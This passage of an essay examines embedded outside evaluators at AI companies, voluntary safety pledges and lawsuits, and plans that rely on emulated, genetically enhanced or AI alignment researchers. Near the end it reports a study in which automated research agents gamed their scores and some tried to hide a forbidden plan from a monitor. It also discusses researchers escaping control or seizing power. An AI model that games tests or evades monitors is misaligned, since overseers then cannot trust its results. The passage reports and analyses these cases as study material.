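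Companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over this, out of concern for trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The two arrangements that followed look like this:

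| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrowly defined details | Confidential details, and claims that rest only on staff conversations it won't confirm |
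| Can the evaluators publicly question what is left out? | Yes | Yes |

Neither company can suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, which is an improvement on a company reporting on itself. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI's announcement cites its later, weaker commitment under the White House accord and doesn't mention the promise. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a four-month pilot with "scoped rules of access". Goodfire, one of OpenAI's three other evaluators, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

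Anthropic's commitment also covers fewer organisations than it might seem to. Only METR has the highest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts.

Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The evaluator pledges partly fit this account. Altman copied the promise at once, but OpenAI took two months to produce a narrower version of the practice. Rivals can easily copy an announcement, and an outsider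 may not notice how much of the practice is missing.

METR's six evaluators are also very few for the roughly 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, since each would have 5,000 to watch. They can examine the company's monitors and procedures and sample what the agents did, but they can't hold an agent's action for approval, and the published terms give them no power to stop a training run.

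### Promises with somebody outside to enforce them

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can take a signatory to court for ignoring it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since named evaluators, and OpenAI presents its choice as support for the accord, so the accord has at least given one company a reason to act.

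State attorneys general have more power over OpenAI. Before allowing the company to restructure in 2025, they obtained commitments that kept its nonprofit parent in charge of safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those commitments cover the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that the nonprofit is accountable for them. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A suit can penalise a company after the harm and perhaps make it more careful, but a court case takes years, far longer than the pauses, which lasted days.

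Companies can also satisfy a law with less than they promised in public. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's law on frontier AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says this document places no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Calvin also objected to a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. In his November essay he wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can add to.

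The essay calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. A law could make the first four enforceable, though only in the United States. In July, employees of AI companies had published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. So far the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't slow development.

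### What the lasting commitments had in common

The promises that have lasted longest put their makers at little disadvantage to rivals. German law has kept worker directors on the boards of older corporations for decades, whatever the owners wanted. IEX has kept its speed bump since 2016 because enough customers prefer it, and anybody who sends an order can time the delay. Anthropic's original pledge had no law or paying customers behind it and set no limit on how long a pause might last. The company gave it up when rivals were close. Its current waits are shorter and have fixed lengths, which may make them easier to keep.

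Organizations can drop even rules that are easy to keep. Taiwan's stock exchange abandoned batch auctions although no domestic rival was taking its business, and a monopoly that consults the public could likewise stop because it preferred to work as others do. This is a reason to let someone other than the team decide when the commitment ends.

None of the AI companies' pauses had this feature. There have been three, all for repairs and all since August 2026, and the longest was planned to last about six weeks. They are so recent that nobody knows whether the companies would pause again after losing customers to a rival that kept going. Anthropic's 14-day wait is as long as the two-week vote in the earlier examples, but nobody outside the company votes on what happens when it ends.

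## What the argument means for plans that rely on faster researchers

AI companies' pauses have so far lasted weeks. Some plans for a safe transition to advanced AI need much more time because they depend on first producing better researchers. Those researchers would work mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. Proposals include emulating human researchers and running them fast, raising the intelligence of biological humans, and handing the research to AI systems.

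### Emulated researchers

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the AI researcher Cole Wyeth treats emulation as proof that a more capable mind can be loyal to a less capable one. He believes that if somebody scanned him and ran the copy faster, he wouldn't exploit the copy and the copy wouldn't scheme against him. He is confident that a typical emulation would care about its original at least enough to want that person to survive. He also thinks near-perfect loyalty is possible, but only for some people.

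Wyeth doesn't believe in general "human values" and wants each system aligned with one person, so an emulated researcher's principal would be the original researcher. Consulting the original would take little time at first, because a fresh emulation already knows what its original would say about most things. The emulation would know much less about what the public thinks. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, points out that emulations wouldn't be aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with one another.

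Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original unless somebody prevents it, and suspects that near-perfect loyalty would usually decay into the weaker kind. One commenter said that his own values had changed in ten years and that a fast copy's would change much sooner. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly because the later self does the judging, and said he could imagine being horrified by what he would become after hundreds of years. At 100 times human speed, the figure Wyeth uses for alignment research, an emulation would live through two or three centuries in two or three years. The original would still be alive to object, and would not be reassured by the emulation's approval of its own changes.

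Since nobody can scan a human brain well enough to emulate it, Wyeth proposes training a program to imitate one person, with recordings of that person's brain activity as a guide. The recordings would grow increasingly out of date during training, so the program would have to predict the person's choices rather than read them off. He expects this to be less efficient than ordinary AI training. People might accept a disadvantage that stayed a fixed multiple, because they would trust their own emulations more than a chatbot, but he guesses that it would grow. Suppose emulations need ten times as much computing power as rival systems for the same work, and the rivals double their efficiency every six months while the emulations don't improve. After a year, the emulations need forty times as much.

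Another commenter imagined a firm that employs only emulated humans competing with one that designs minds from scratch. The designed minds might hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and they might split into several minds and merge again. The commenter asked which firm would win.

Wyeth thought the first firm had several ways to win:

- Governments might outlaw the second firm's methods.
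- Society might curb corporate power, and emulations might become intelligent enough to coordinate.
- A small team of early emulations might carry out a "pivotal act", a single step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI.
- Emulations might learn to improve themselves at almost no disadvantage, so that a modest early advantage would last.

Only the last of these wins the competition rather than ending it. Winning requires a growth penalty close to zero, and Wyeth himself says that self-improvement without a pause seems very hard. He mainly hopes that the dangerous kinds of AI research stop while emulations work on alignment 100 times faster than people do.

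Even then, consultation would remove most of the speed advantage. A team at *s* = 100 that asks a question every subjective working week and waits a day for the answer has an effective speed of about 1.6. To keep half its speed, it would have to work 2,400 subjective hours between questions, more than a year of full-time work. So either the pause would have to be long enough for a slow team to finish, or the team would have to ask questions very rarely.

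Dai asked why the first emulations would emulate everybody else once they had power. Wyeth answered that he couldn't guarantee his own place among them, though he would fight for it. If he got one, he would probably emulate many members of the online rationalist community next rather than rule alone. Other people's access would then depend on whether he is right about his own character. Wyeth also thought that more than ten emulations could band together against any bad ones, as people do now.

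Wyeth suggested choosing the first emulations for philosophical competence. Dai objected that this would make them unrepresentative, for example by including far more atheists than the general population, and that many people would oppose the plan for that reason. Hanson expects the labour market to favour religious ems, so market selection would also produce an unrepresentative group, but one more religious than the public.

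### Research behind closed doors

Few people would accept a plan to shut a group of safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and then act on whatever they concluded. The same idea can sound reasonable when the researchers are emulations and the ten years pass in five weeks, even though a simulated world would probably feel stranger than the house, and whoever ran it could alter the researchers' moods.

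Researchers now work in many institutions with different habits, and they learn from critics, failed experiments and ordinary life. That contact also keeps their moral views connected to everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that scientists tend to keep a favourite theory until reality has refuted it many times. A sealed team would meet fewer refutations. If its manager kept copying whichever members the others found most convincing, the team might fill up with people who were good at convincing each other.

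The danger depends on how much subjective time the task takes and whether outsiders can check the result. Ten copies of a mathematician could each spend a subjective week, or ten minutes of clock time at *s* = 1,000, proving a list of theorems. Few people's values change much in a week, and anybody could check the proofs. Asking researchers to think about morality for ten thousand years is much riskier, because their values could change along the way and nobody outside could check the conclusion.

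Advocates of such plans reply that a team could spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift, and that a virtual town with a few hundred residents, including friends and family, would be far healthier than a blank room. The town answers the worry about loneliness better than the worry about feedback, since its residents would all be living inside the same project. Regular consultation would help a little with feedback, because the team would have to explain itself to people who didn't share its assumptions.

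### Enhanced humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if governments first shut down frontier AI development, the most promising option is to make some humans more intelligent. They think alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake, much as alchemists couldn't tell how far they were from making gold. People a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalisations. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". They acknowledge that such a team might still try to seize power, and recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and designing the institution around them carefully.

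Waiting would be a mild problem for enhanced humans, because they would live at roughly ordinary speed. Someone who thought twice as fast would experience a one-day wait as two days. Nobody could copy enhanced humans, so selection among them would work mainly through careers, as employers competed to hire them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on methods of enhancement, also supports the idea. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it wouldn't, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists the reasons he can think of for the opposite conclusion. He considers many of them false or misleading as stated, but some give him pause.

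One of these reasons is that enhancement might speed up research more than regulation. Progress towards AGI depends heavily on difficult new ideas, which very intelligent people are good at producing. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger, giving people time to absorb it and getting busy legislators' attention. Most of the people who would need persuading are already alive and would get little enhancement. Past some threshold, researchers might escape regulators' control, as tax evaders and media pirates often do. Benson-Tilsen adds that society might be worse at noticing when enhanced people were mistaken or lying. The principals of enhanced researchers could answer every question in time without understanding what they were approving.

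Alignment research might also gain less from faster researchers than research on making AI more capable would. It offers fewer useful experiments, its ideas combine less readily, and it requires patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, dangerous AI that was going to arrive before alignment was solved would still do so, at an earlier date.

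A commenter argued that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and hardly any of them work on the risks of AI. This is better evidence about what clever people choose to do than about what they could do, but enhancement helps only if they choose well. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about this. He expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable, but that it would also be important to foster other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a healthy intellectual culture. His partial answer to the problem of control is to make enhancement widely available, so that the majority can keep up with the few who would misuse it.

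Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this race by putting the shutdown first. They say that enhanced researchers couldn't beat the AI industry to a solution in six years and would need years or decades. But the shutdown is a regulation that enhanced researchers might evade. Inspectors could find a large data centre fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble finding theoretical work on ordinary computers, which is the kind of work Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up most directly. The plan therefore depends on whether a shutdown could last for a generation while some of the people it restrained became more intelligent.

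Producing enhanced researchers would probably take a generation. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method in five to ten years. The children would then have to grow up, so the first of them would start research about 30 years after the money arrived, unless a faster method such as brain implants worked. No AI company has a lead close to that long. If a pause did last 30 years, consultation would take up little of it, since a team could stop all work for 50 two-week votes and lose about 6% of its time.

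### AI researchers

AI systems are the only one of these three kinds of researcher already at work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of how alignment research can keep up now that AI models help build their successors. By August, Anthropic had said that it might one day want Claude to align those successors directly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small AI model. The agents shared their results, and a separate program scored every attempt. The program kept one benchmark hidden from the agents,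 and the top-scoring method improved the model on that benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each score and the humans couldn't. The best of about 150 noisy attempts will also look better than it is.

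Another result bears more directly on consultation. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so agents that had stopped to ask for advice on methods would have gained nothing from the wait. People had already made the most important decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
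| What counts as misbehaviour, and how to measure it | The human researchers, who checked samples from each benchmark by hand |
| Which methods to try | The agents |
| How much general ability the model may lose | A statistical rule that the researchers set beforehand |
| Whether a method breaks the rules | A monitor running on the same Claude model as the agents |
| Whether the result is safe to release | Nobody, because the study did not cover it |

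The third decision could have used another look. The winning methods lowered the small models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The rule rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be explained by chance, and with 200 test questions, none of these losses was large enough. Some principals might have accepted a less obedient model in exchange for a more honest one, but the agents had no reason to ask them.

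Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate the tests. If a company built each new generation of researchers from its highest scorers, it would select for any trick that the monitor missed. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a company that judged researchers only by results would tend to choose teams despite the worse alignment.

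In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. People could have taken one day to review the plan and another to review the result, which would have extended the work from 60 hours to 108. A leading model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks. Two days is about 4% of that, so even a company with a short lead could make time for these reviews.

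The arrangement works when people can decide in advance how to measure success. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or used to be too minor to matter. Dai argues that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well release it with problems they can't see. Solving only the visible problems could therefore lead to a dangerous release sooner. All ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study were visible in this sense. Fixing them is still worthwhile, because they do harm and having agents fix them frees people to look for less obvious problems. But the company would have to use the freed time that way, and its agents would have to report things that no score rewards them for reporting.

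*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that good alignment research requires a correct understanding of what values are, and that philosophers are nowhere near agreeing on one. An AI researcher could act on its best guess, but it would then be choosing a successor's values on behalf of everybody who will live with that successor. It should leave that decision to people, along with any decision to release a system that nobody could recall.

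In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai doubts that people could answer all such questions soon. He thinks some risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades. One example is the risk to the welfare of AI systems, since protecting it may require a good understanding of consciousness. If he is right, a team that asked its principals how to treat a possibly conscious successor would have to wait for progress in philosophy, and a faster reply from them wouldn't help.
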